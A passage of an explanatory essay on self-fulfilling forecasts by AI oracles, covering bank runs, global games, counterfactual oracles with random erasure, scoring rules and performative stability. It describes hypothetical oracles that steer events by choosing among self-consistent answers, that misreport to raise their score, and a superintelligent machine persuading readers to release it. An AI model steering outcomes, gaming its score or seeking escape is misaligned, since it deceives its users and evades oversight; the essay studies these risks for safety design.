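They compare this to an urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, she puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few draws affect the result most, because the urn holds few balls at that point. Identical urns can therefore end up with different proportions, whereas the starting value on the founder's curve determines where it ends.

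In the main version of the model, newcomers with random beliefs replace people who die, and everyone gives more weight to recent events. Public opinion then never settles. Its average over a very long period is one half, but with the model's settings that average takes longer to emerge than most people live, so it is little help to forecasters.

Bouchaud and Farmer also consider an S-shaped relation between average belief and true probability. If its slope at the midpoint is at most about 1, one half is the only stable value. If the slope is clearly greater, one half becomes unstable and a stable value appears on either side of it. Opinion stays near one of these values for a long time, until chance events push it past one half and it switches quickly to the other. How long it stays depends so sensitively on the details that they consider it unknowable in practice.

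### Investors who wait for one another

A reaction like the founder's can arise when each investor gains by investing only if others invest too. Economists call this a coordination game. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with a two-person example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if she doesn't, where θ measures the quality of the project. If θ is above 1, each person should invest whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, neither should. If θ is 0.6, an investor gains 0.6 if the other person invests and loses 0.4 if she doesn't. Both investing and both staying out are then equilibria, meaning that neither person would gain by changing only her own decision.

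With many investors, the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the proportion of the others who invest. At θ = 0.6, investing is worthwhile if more than 40% of the others do it. If an oracle announces that 30% will invest, and everyone believes it, nobody invests. If it announces 50%, everybody does. The correct announcements are 0% and 100%, because the share who invest jumps from none to all when the announcement passes 40%.

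Differences between investors' cut-offs smooth out the jump, just as uncertainty about a single investor's cut-off does. Suppose the startup's probability of success equals the proportion of investors who invest. Then g(p) is the proportion with cut-offs at or below p, and its slope at p measures how densely cut-offs cluster there.

If a fifth of them always invest, a fifth never do, and the cut-offs of the rest lie evenly between 0 and 1, then g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only self-consistent answer is 0.5. Now suppose instead that a tenth always invest, a tenth never do, and the remaining cut-offs all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In that case 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, and the slope in the middle is 4. Several answers become possible when many people change their minds at about the same number. (If everyone's cut-offs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the result is g(p) = p.)

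### A bank run in numbers

Merton's parable of a bank run became a formal model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), which showed that a healthy bank can have two equilibria. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a worked example. A hundred depositors put in $1 each. The bank invests the money, and each dollar invested returns $1 if the bank sells early and $2 if it waits. Anyone can withdraw $1.28 early, and those who wait share whatever is left. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early, and nobody else can tell who they are.

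If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its investments. The other 68 grow to $136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors about $1.81. That is more than $1.28, so waiting was the right decision. But if 79 people withdraw, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100, so anyone who expects this should try to withdraw as well.

If a fraction f of depositors withdraw, each of those who wait gets 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f), which is more than 1.28 as long as f is below 0.5625. A trusted public forecast below that figure leads 25% to withdraw, and one above it leads everyone to withdraw, so the self-consistent forecasts are 0.25 and 1. Both are stable because a slightly wrong forecast, such as 0.27 or 0.97, leads to the same withdrawals as the correct one. A forecast of exactly 0.5625 would leave patient depositors indifferent between withdrawing and waiting, and it would come true only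 if exactly 56.25% of all depositors happened to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig exclude such cases as economically meaningless.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a smoother version in which a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a bank run. The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the slopes are 0.4, about 1.23 and 0.64. The shape is the same as in the founder's example, but the boundary between the basins, at 0.6, is lower.

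Both outcomes of the bank example satisfy the theory of rational expectations, because everyone's forecast of withdrawals is correct in each. Some economists use models with several equilibria of this kind to explain how changes in belief drive economic fluctuations. The event that moves people from one equilibrium to another may have nothing to do with the economy, in which case economists call it a sunspot. Diamond and Dybvig's examples of possible triggers include sunspots, a bad earnings report and "a negative government forecast".

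Marginal Revolution's *My criticism of the Diamond-Dybvig model* (2022), a post on an economics blog, accepts the model's logic but calls it unrealistic, because virtually all the bank runs its author knows of began with insolvency. If that is right, forecasts of a run may usually come true because the bank was already failing, and g may be flatter than the stories suggest. Coordination could still matter, because a weak bank may fail sooner, or fail when it could have survived, if each depositor fears that the others will withdraw. Morris and Shin analyse a model in which this happens even though there is only one equilibrium.

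### How private doubts can leave one equilibrium

Morris and Shin think that models often have several equilibria because of two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone knows the facts about the economy and knows that everyone else knows them. The second is that in equilibrium everyone is certain what the others will do. Global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993, drop the first assumption, and without it the second no longer holds.

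Now suppose that neither of the two investors knows θ exactly. All values of θ are equally likely beforehand, and each investor privately sees an estimate of θ with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1.

1. An investor whose estimate is below 0 stays out, because she expects to lose even if the other invests.
2. An investor whose estimate is slightly above 0 knows that the other's estimate is almost as likely to be below 0 as above it. She therefore faces nearly an even chance of investing alone, and stays out too. Working this through, nobody with an estimate below about 0.15 invests.
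3. Knowing this, an investor with an estimate slightly above 0.15 has the same worry about the new boundary, which moves up to about 0.25. Repeating the argument pushes it towards 0.5.
4. The same reasoning runs downwards from 1. Investors with estimates above 1 always invest, which makes investing safe for those slightly below, and so on down to 0.5.

The only strategy left is to invest if the estimate is above 0.5, however small the errors are. Someone whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not, and so expects to break even. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both almost certainly stay out, although both would have gained by investing together. With small private errors, only one of the two equilibria remains, and it may be the worse one.

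### How public information can bring several back

Now suppose that both investors also see a public estimate of θ, which they know has a standard deviation of τ. Write σ for the standard deviation of the private errors and y for the public estimate. Each investor combines her two estimates into one, giving more weight to the more precise, and invests if the result is above some cut-off κ. Morris and Shin show that an equilibrium cut-off must satisfy

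κ = Φ(√γ (κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is another fixed-point equation, and the slope condition applies again. The right-hand side is steepest at κ = y, where its slope is √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28, there is only one cut-off. If it is larger, there are several for some values of y.

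If private errors are again 0.1 and the public estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, γ is about 3.5 and the cut-off is unique. If the public estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.15, γ rises to about 11.7, and when y = 0.5 there are three possible cut-offs, at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. People invest in almost anything that isn't a clear loss if the cut-off is 0.07, and in almost nothing if it is 0.93. The public estimate is still less precise than each investor's private one. It makes such a difference because each investor knows that the other has seen it, and so can guess what the other believes.

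Public information has a disproportionate effect even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose the public estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 and drops by 0.01 from 0.5. An investor at the cut-off who cared only about θ would need her private estimate to be 0.0025 higher to make up for the drop. Because she also cares about what the other investor will do, she needs it to be about 0.039 higher, roughly fifteen times as much. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier, and it is largest just before several equilibria appear. As indirect evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl television advertising. Advertisers of products that people prefer to share with others, such as beer and the Apple Macintosh, paid extra per viewer for an audience that large, but advertisers of batteries did not.

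### What this means for a public oracle

An accurate oracle that announces its answer to everyone provides very precise public information. Before the announcement, the founder's investors may have private opinions that differ enough to leave only one possible outcome, which would fit a single baseline of 0.4. The announcement can make more than one outcome possible, and this becomes more likely as the oracle becomes more accurate. Even if the oracle stays silent, the single outcome may not last long, since market prices also combine private information and make it public.

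The public estimate in Morris and Shin's model is only about the quality of the project. Similarly, an oracle could publish what it knew about the startup's order book, but this might leave the investors with several equilibria and no indication of which to expect. From a forecast of success, each investor can also infer what the others are likely to do. If they all expect one another to act on the forecast, announcing 0.9 can produce the optimistic outcome and announcing 0.1 the pessimistic one.

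This can happen even if the investors do not believe the oracle. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect the others to act on it. Similarly, an investor who thinks the oracle is a gimmick may still hold back after it announces 0.1 if she expects the other investors to take it seriously. The oracle's estimate of g therefore has to account for what investors believe about one another, as well as how far each of them trusts the oracle.

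Another option is to change people's incentives. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it will stop early withdrawals after the first 25. Patient depositors would then get $1.81 by waiting, whatever the others did, so none would have a reason to run. The reaction function would become flat, and 0.25 would be the only self-consistent forecast. Deposit insurance has the same effect. The founder could similarly promise to return everyone's money unless the round reaches a minimum size, which would protect investors from being the only ones to invest.

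Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could limit their use of an oracle that reports self-consistent answers to questions with exactly one such answer, and a desirable one. They would first have to check whether a question meets that condition. This is easy when the reaction function is flat, because a rough estimate is enough to show that its slope stays well below 1. In the founder's case, an error of half a percentage point in the estimate of g could determine whether the oracle finds one self-consistent answer or three.

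## The view that the oracle should describe a world in which nobody reads the answer

The founder's question has three self-consistent answers only because people react to what the oracle announces. She could instead ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. In that world, the startup's chance is 0.4 whatever number the oracle writes down. The reaction function is therefore flat, and 0.4 is the only correct answer. The oracle also doesn't need to work out how investors would respond to 0.1 or 0.9.

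This view is attractive mainly because it leaves the oracle no choice between answers. An oracle that may announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 can decide whether the company will probably fail or probably succeed, without giving an incorrect answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive system called Scientist AI, warns that a system with hidden goals could exploit this freedom to steer events. It therefore considers it critical that each query have a single valid probability, and suggests asking what would happen if the system's output were deleted immediately.

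Someone could try to build an oracle that picks whichever self-consistent answer is best for humanity. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes object that such an oracle would need the right values, and people hoped to avoid the problem of giving a machine the right values by building one that only answers questions.

### Hiding the answer at random

Nobody can score a prediction about a world that never occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, solve this by making the unread world occur now and then. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

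1. The founder asks a question that a machine can check later, such as whether her company's accounts for 2029 show an operating profit.
2. The oracle writes down an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E. Suppose its probability is 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do the founder and her investors read the answer.
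5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the accounts and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was.

The reward is I_E × S(F, o). Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting is best when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One such rule is −(F − o)². For the founder's startup, the average score in the erased cases is

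−0.4(1 − o)² − 0.6o² = −0.24 − (o − 0.4)²,

which is highest at o = 0.4. An answer of 0.9 would score −0.49 on average, about twice as bad. The 1% probability of erasure scales all these rewards down equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best. In general, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected outcome given an erasure, and it doesn't depend on o because nobody reads o in those cases. The founder therefore sees the answer 99% of the time, although the oracle earns its reward only in the other 1%.

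Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for the worst case they could think of, an arbitrarily intelligent machine that gains most by escaping and can write a message that would persuade its readers to release it. Destroying every answer would be safe but useless. With random erasure, such a message earns the machine nothing, because the reward is already zero if people read it, and there is nobody to persuade if it is erased. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram of an actual world and a counterfactual world, in which the reward depends only on the counterfactual one.

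*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning, where an erasure means that the operators have picked the case as a training example. They must pick unpredictably, after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot treat training cases differently from the rest. The post also disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that the design is safe. For example, a hostile party might gain control of the reward system, or training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the erased cases.

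The design also limits what people can ask. The question "will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automated system has no result to compare with the answer. Learning is slow too, because at a 1% erasure rate the operators get one training example from every hundred questions, and for questions like the founder's they wait years for it.

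*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle calculates with. Users then always get their answers, but there are no real erased cases to check the answers against. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies another problem with imagined premises. The probability of success given that nobody reads the answer is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that nobody reads it. If the oracle is certain that people always read its answers, this is zero divided by zero, so any number fits and the question again has many answers. Real erasures prevent this by giving the premise a probability above zero.

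### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the 26 fictional companies from the first section. If nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the public sees the prediction, the company's profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with one input for each company and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons.

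The average squared error fell to zero in the erased rounds. It did not in the rounds where the public saw the prediction, because the network was predicting profits for a situation that no longer held.

For the company whose undisturbed profit is 6, a fully trained oracle predicts 6. When the public reads this, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is 1.8 too low. Every profitable company earns 30% more than its published prediction. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the squared error in the public rounds settles at about 19, a typical miss of more than four units of profit.

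Both curves follow from the rule the experimenters chose, so they are no evidence about how real investors behave. The rule's slope is 0.6, so each company has exactly one self-consistent prediction. For the company above it is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy is lost under the counterfactual reading in a setting where the self-referential reading also allows only one answer.

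### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects that the premise of the counterfactual question is false for anyone who reads the answer. Once the founder has read "0.4", she is not in the world where nobody reads it. Random erasure means the premise could be true beforehand, but the premise is still false whenever she reads the answer.

For her startup, the gap is about nine percentage points, because announcing 0.4 lowers the chance of success to 0.308. Suppose an investor would get back three times her stake if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. Based on the announcement, the investor expects to get back €1.20 for every euro she puts in. She should expect about €0.92, so an answer that is correct for a world in which nobody reads it leads her to invest at an expected loss.

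Defenders of the counterfactual reading can accept all this and still want the baseline, and the case for it is clearest in medicine. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes QRISK3, a model that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which can lower the risk. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, whose doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-consistent score might be 30%, because it would lead doctors to give a mild treatment that leaves the risk at that level. The score would be accurate, but the patient would get less treatment than she needs. A score of 50%, her untreated risk, would prompt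 stronger treatment, which would bring her actual risk below the score.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* supports this more generally by showing that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because its use has changed nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* similarly argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks should want self-defeating predictions.

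The method that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose for updating risk scores is very close to erasure. A hospital withholds the score from a randomly chosen group of patients, whom doctors treat without it, and statisticians refit the model on that group. If they refitted it on everyone else, the model would underestimate the danger to patients whose high scores had led to treatment. Some of the held-out patients are harmed because they miss a treatment that the score would have prompted. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from the method grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population a thousand times larger has a hundred times the harm, or a tenth as much per person.

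A doctor wants the untreated risk because she hasn't yet decided on the treatment. The founder is in a similar position if she is deciding whether to hire a new sales director and wants to know how the company stands without one. But the investor is deciding whether to buy in after the announcement, so the number she needs is 0.31.

### Small gaps and corrections

The gap also matters less when people react weakly. Suppose each announcement in the startup example moved the chance only a tenth as far from 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would then lead to a chance of 0.391. The only self-consistent answer would be about 0.39, which is close enough to 0.4 that the founder could use either.

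A medical example suggests how small such differences can be. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 709 prostate cancer patients in Turin to simulate what would have happened if none had had their prostate removed. About 43% of the real patients had the operation. In the simulation, 7.4% of patients developed metastases within five years, compared with 6.8% in reality, and the existing prediction model needed little correction. The difference was small partly because more of the simulated patients died of other causes first. The comparison with the founder is loose, since the study removes a treatment and not a forecast. The simulation also relies on the data including everything that influenced both the choice of surgery and the outcome, an assumption that random erasure doesn't need.

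The size of the gap depends specifically on how people react when the oracle announces the baseline. If the founder's investors already expected 0.4, hearing "0.4" might change nothing, even if hearing "0.9" would change a great deal. The baseline would then be one of the self-consistent answers.

But weak reactions also tend to leave only one self-consistent answer, as in the scaled-down example. The counterfactual reading was attractive because of cases like the founder's, where the announcement can move the chance from 0.05 to 0.95, and in that case its answer is off by nine percentage points.

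If she knows the reaction function, she could try to correct for this herself by looking up g(0.4) and concluding that her real chance is 0.31. This works if she keeps the corrected number to herself and isn't discouraged by it. If she publishes it, she has to correct again, and further corrections take her to 0.1, just as re-asking did. Heitzig proves that such corrections always converge to a self-consistent answer if the reaction function is continuous and never falls.

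The oracle may not be able to help her with the correction either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network received no feedback from the public rounds, so it could not learn the 70% and 60% rule. The operators could do as the experimenters did and record outcomes in the public rounds without training on them, to measure how far off the answers usually are. Later work on Scientist AI uses conditional questions that are directly about the reaction.

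### Chains of counterfactual oracles

People whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle. Suppose that in the startup example each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure, and the founder consults the second only when the first one's answer has been erased. The second oracle is rewarded only when both answers have been erased and nobody has read a forecast, so it answers 0.4. The first oracle is rewarded whenever its own answer is erased, and in 99% of those cases people read the second oracle's 0.4, which makes the chance 0.308. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 0.308 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.31. The founder mistakes this for the chance when nobody reads a forecast, and when everyone reads it, her chance falls to 0.23.

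One repair is to judge each oracle only on cases where the other's answer is erased too. Both then answer 0.4. But if the erasures are independent, both answers are erased together only once in 10,000 questions, so the operators need to share one random draw. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that rival groups would also have to coordinate on this, or their oracles would learn from one another's published predictions. Even with perfect coordination, Heitzig's objection still applies, because the founder reads the answer.

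Operators could also use a chain of oracles to try to close that gap. They judge the first oracle on cases where every oracle is silent, and each later oracle on cases where people have read the previous oracle's answer and nothing later. Each oracle then has only one correct answer. If investors respond only to the latest number, the answers are 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on, the same as if the founder had kept re-asking.

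Each answer is correct until people read it. Reading it causes an error of 9.2 percentage points for the first oracle, 8.1 for the second, 5.7 for the third and 3.4 for the fourth. For the eleventh, the error is less than a tenth of a point, but by then the answer is 0.101. The chain has become a search for a self-consistent answer, and the baseline determines which one it finds. In the election with the strong underdog effect, where each correction overshoots, a longer chain would increase the error.

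Chains can also form without anyone planning them. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other oracle's. If two oracles answer the startup question this way, each answer must be g of the other. Because g is increasing, the two answers must be equal, so both are 0.1, both 0.8 or both 0.9. These are the same three self-consistent answers as before, even though each oracle is answering a counterfactual question.

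To prevent this, the question would have to assume a world without any oracles. Rubi and Johannes note that nobody knows how to train for such a world, and that it might differ too much from ours for its predictions to be useful. It would also still have human forecasters, who make self-fulfilling predictions too. They also suggest assuming that a simpler oracle with fixed answers replaces the real one. The founder's question then has a single answer again, but that answer depends on the stand-in. If the stand-in always announces 0.3, the real oracle should answer 0.22, and if it always announces 0.95, the real oracle should answer 0.93. Whoever picks the stand-in therefore has much the same power over the founder's company as an oracle choosing between 0.1 and 0.9.

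## The view that scoring and training can settle the answer

Developers could also reward the oracle for accuracy and let the founder hear whichever answer scores highest or whichever one training arrives at. This works for questions about eclipses, because under a proper scoring rule an oracle scores highest by reporting what it believes. But for the founder's question, none of the three announcements that turn out exactly right (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9) gets the highest score.

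### Why the best-scoring answer is wrong

Oesterheld and colleagues work mainly with the quadratic score. If the oracle announces p, it receives 2p − p² − (1 − p)² when the startup succeeds and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² when it fails. If the true probability of success is q, the average score is

S(p, q) = q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The other two terms measure how predictable the startup is. They add up to 1 if its fate is certain and to 0.5 if success and failure are equally likely. An oracle that can't affect q can change only the penalty, so it does best by announcing q. For the founder's startup, however, q is g(p), so the announcement also changes how predictable the startup is.

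| Announcement | Chance afterwards | Predictability | Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.574 | 0.017 | 0.557 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

Announcements of 0 and 1 score highest. Each is five percentage points from the true probability, which lowers the score by 0.005, but announcing 1 instead of 0.9 makes the outcome more predictable, which raises it by 0.085. An oracle that maximised this score would tell the founder that her company was certain to fail or certain to succeed, and both answers would score equally well.

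A different scoring rule can break the tie. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to what happened, and developers train language models on its negative, the cross-entropy loss. An oracle that announces 0 or 1 and is wrong scores minus infinity, which rules out both announcements. For the founder's curve, the best announcement is then about 0.975, which leads to a 0.944 chance of success and an average score of −0.232. The best pessimistic announcement, about 0.02, scores −0.255, and the self-consistent answers 0.1 and 0.9 both score −0.325. The founder would probably be pleased with this oracle, but only because her investors' reactions are slightly asymmetric. With a slightly different curve, the same rule would favour telling her that she was almost sure to fail.

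### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the founder's case is typical. Their results cover all strictly proper scoring rules, those for which honesty is the only best policy when the forecast has no influence. For any such rule, let H(p) be the average score of a report p that is correct. H is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and if H is smooth the average score of a report p is H(p) + H′(p)(q − p) when the true probability is q. If q is g(p), raising the announcement changes the score at the rate

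H″(p)(g(p) − p) + H′(p)g′(p).

At a self-consistent answer, g(p) − p is zero, so the score's rate of change is H′(p)g′(p). A self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be best only if the reaction is flat there or H′(p) is zero. For the quadratic score, H′(p) is 4p − 2, which is zero only at one half. At the founder's 0.9, the rate is 1.6 × 0.79, or about 1.27. Announcing 0.91 instead raises the score by about 0.012 and makes the forecast wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. Small errors reduce the score very little because the penalty depends on their square, while the gain from predictability is roughly proportional to the change in the announcement.

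They also show that if a reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then, with probability 1, no best report strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent.

Even when only one answer is self-consistent, another report can score higher. In fact, for every strictly proper rule and every p* between 0 and 1, some reaction function has p* as its only self-consistent answer but lets another report score higher. The proof starts with g(p) = p, where every report is self-consistent. Since H is strictly convex, some report p′ scores higher than p*. Tilting the line slightly around p*, so that its slope is just below 1, leaves p* as the only self-consistent answer. If the tilt is small enough, the scores change so little that p′ still scores higher.

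Even a weak reaction can cause an error. Suppose a second startup has a straight reaction line with slope 0.2, and its only self-consistent answer is 0.7. The best report under the quadratic score is about 0.77, and the chance of success is then about 0.71. Exaggerating raises the oracle's score by only 0.005, but an oracle that maximises its score will still do it.

There is a limit to the exaggeration. If the slope of g is never steeper than L in either direction, the best report satisfies

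|p − g(p)| ≤ L × |H′(p)| / H″(p).

Under the quadratic score, the right-hand side is L × |p − ½|, so the error is at most L/2. With a slope of 0.2, the error can reach ten percentage points. For example, if a line with that slope crosses the diagonal at 0.875, the best report is 1 but the chance of success is 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is lower, about 0.22L. When L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent answer, and the report's distance from it is at most the limit for the chosen score divided by 1 − L.

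Oesterheld and colleagues ran numerical tests with straight reaction lines and found that, for every slope up to 0.5, at least one line reaches these limits. At steeper slopes the largest error falls again, because the line gets closer to the diagonal, where every announcement is correct.

### A remedy for yes-or-no questions, and its price

By this bound, the error is small if H′ is small compared with H″ everywhere, and some rules for questions with two possible outcomes meet this condition. One family has H′(p) = e^(kp), where k is a number the designer picks. The oracle receives e^(kp)(1/k + 1 − p) if the startup succeeds and e^(kp)(1/k − p) if it fails. The ratio of H′ to H″ is then 1/k at every p, so the error is at most L/k, and the designer can make it arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough k.

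The founder's curve has a maximum slope of about 1.33, so k = 133 keeps the error within one percentage point. But the penalty for a given misreport is then about four billion times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an AI trained this way might be much worse at predicting near one half than near two thirds, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in the other. They prove that every rule that guarantees small errors has this defect, even among middling probabilities, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The gap is smaller when the outcome reacts weakly to the prediction. With a slope of 0.2 and the same one-point tolerance, k can be 20, and the penalty at 2/3 is about 28 times the penalty at 1/2.

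The remedy makes the oracle nearly honest, but the scoring rule still favours one self-consistent answer over the others. Under the exponential rule, correct reports of high probabilities score more than correct reports of low ones. The oracle would tell the founder that her chance of success is about 0.92, and her actual chance would be just under that. If the designer reversed the rule to favour low probabilities, the oracle would report about 0.09 and she would probably fail. Both reports would be within a percentage point of her actual chance.

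An oracle that maximises its score cannot avoid some preference of this kind. Because H is strictly convex, a self-consistent answer that lies between two others can never have the highest expected score of the three. This rules out 0.8 for the founder under every strictly proper rule, and the shape of H determines the choice between 0.1 and 0.9.

Even the costly remedy fails if a question has three or more outcomes, as it would if the founder wanted separate probabilities for failure, modest success and a large sale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error on such questions for every reaction up to a given strength. When reactions are weak, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to their strength.

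They also simulated questions with five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each question they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome the oracle might announce as certain. If the oracle spread its probability over several outcomes, the result was the average of these distributions, weighted by the announced probabilities. They generated 1,000 questions and dropped 52 that took longer than two minutes to compute. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. Half of the errors were between 0.042 and 0.138.

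These figures depend on how strongly the simulated world reacted to forecasts. The probabilities that resulted from announcing one outcome as certain were unrelated to those that resulted from announcing another, and few real forecasts have so much influence. The simulation shows that large errors can occur without a specially constructed reaction, but we can't use it to estimate how large a real oracle's errors would be.

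### Holding the outcome fixed

The errors so far come from an oracle that chooses its report and the report's effect together. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the terms "performatively optimal" and "performatively stable". A report is performatively optimal if no other report would score higher once its own effects are included. As with the multicalibrated forecasts, a report is performatively stable if no other report would score higher on the outcomes that this report produces. In symbols, p is optimal if it maximises S(p, g(p)), and stable if r = p maximises S(r, g(p)) over all reports r, with g(p) held fixed.

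Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent answers. The report 0.9 is stable because the founder's chance is 0.9 when she hears it, and 0.9 scores best on startups with that chance. The report 1 is optimal but not stable, because her chance is 0.95 when she hears it, and a report of 0.95 would have scored better on startups with that chance.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part picks a report that scores well given the oracle's current belief, and the other updates the belief to match what would happen after that report. The game is in equilibrium, with neither part wanting to change its choice, only when the report is self-consistent. If the first part moves first and anticipates the second's response, it picks the performatively optimal report,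 which for the founder is 0 or 1. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Partial Agency* draws the same distinction for games in general. A player's strategy affects her payoff through her own actions and through other players' knowledge of her strategy, but in a standard equilibrium she optimises only through her actions.

The phrase "stop gradient" comes from programming. A gradient shows how to adjust a model to improve its score, and programmers can tell the software to treat some quantity as constant when computing the gradient. Here, that quantity is the outcome.

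Ordinary training on recorded outcomes does this without being instructed to. Suppose an oracle announces 1 to many startups like the founder's, and 5% fail. For each failure, the training software computes how a different report would have scored, and lowers the next report. It doesn't account for whether a different report would have changed which startups failed. Under the quadratic score, the average adjustment is proportional to g(p) − p, which is −0.05 at an announcement of 1, so the reports fall until they settle at 0.9.

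### Procedures that settle without choosing

Several procedures keep the outcome fixed in this way. The simplest is to repeatedly retrain the oracle fully on the outcomes of its last report. This is the same process as the founder's re-asking, so whether the oracle settles on 0.1 or 0.9 depends on the basin it starts in.

Small adjustments can lead to a self-consistent answer when complete retraining does not. In the election with the strong underdog effect, full corrections led away from the correct forecast of 52. If the pollster starts at 55 and moves only a fifth of the way towards each result, she publishes 53.5, then 52.75, halving the distance to 52 each time. Treutlein and Hudson prove that such adjustments converge to a self-consistent answer if they start near it, the steps are small enough, and the slope of the reaction at that answer is below 1. A steep negative slope therefore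 no longer prevents convergence, but the answer 0.8 in the founder's case remains unstable.

Another way to judge the oracle is by its regret, which is the difference between its total score and that of an imaginary rival. The rival knows the oracle's reports and the reaction function, but nobody reads the rival's forecasts, so they don't affect the outcome. Announcing 1 to the founder scores 0.90 on average, but a rival who reports 0.95 on the same outcomes scores 0.905, so the oracle's regret is 0.005. Announcing 0.9 scores only 0.82, but the rival can't do better on those outcomes, so the regret is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an oracle's average regret approaches zero exactly when its average prediction error does. Even then, the reports may keep moving among several self-consistent answers. If people also read and reacted to the rival's forecasts,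 an oracle could match the rival only by finding the performatively optimal report.

Markets of many small traders have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader submits a forecast and the public sees an average weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The market pays each trader according to a proper scoring rule. A trader with 1% of the capital barely moves the published number, so she gains almost nothing by trying to change the startup's fate. In the founder's case, under the quadratic score, her forecast differs from the startup's true chance by at most two thirds of a percentage point. If every trader is that small, the published average is nearly self-consistent. But a single large trader can distort the average, even if the small traders, who know how the public will react to it, stay accurate. The result assumes that all traders know the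 reaction function and report once, at the same time, and that the market reaches an equilibrium. Traders who colluded could act like one large trader.

None of these procedures gives anyone much reward for moving the world from one self-consistent answer to another. The answer a procedure reaches depends on where it starts and on chance during training. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than an oracle that optimises its choice of answer, especially if most of the self-consistent answers are harmless. They still think it would be safest to ask only about things the oracle can't influence.

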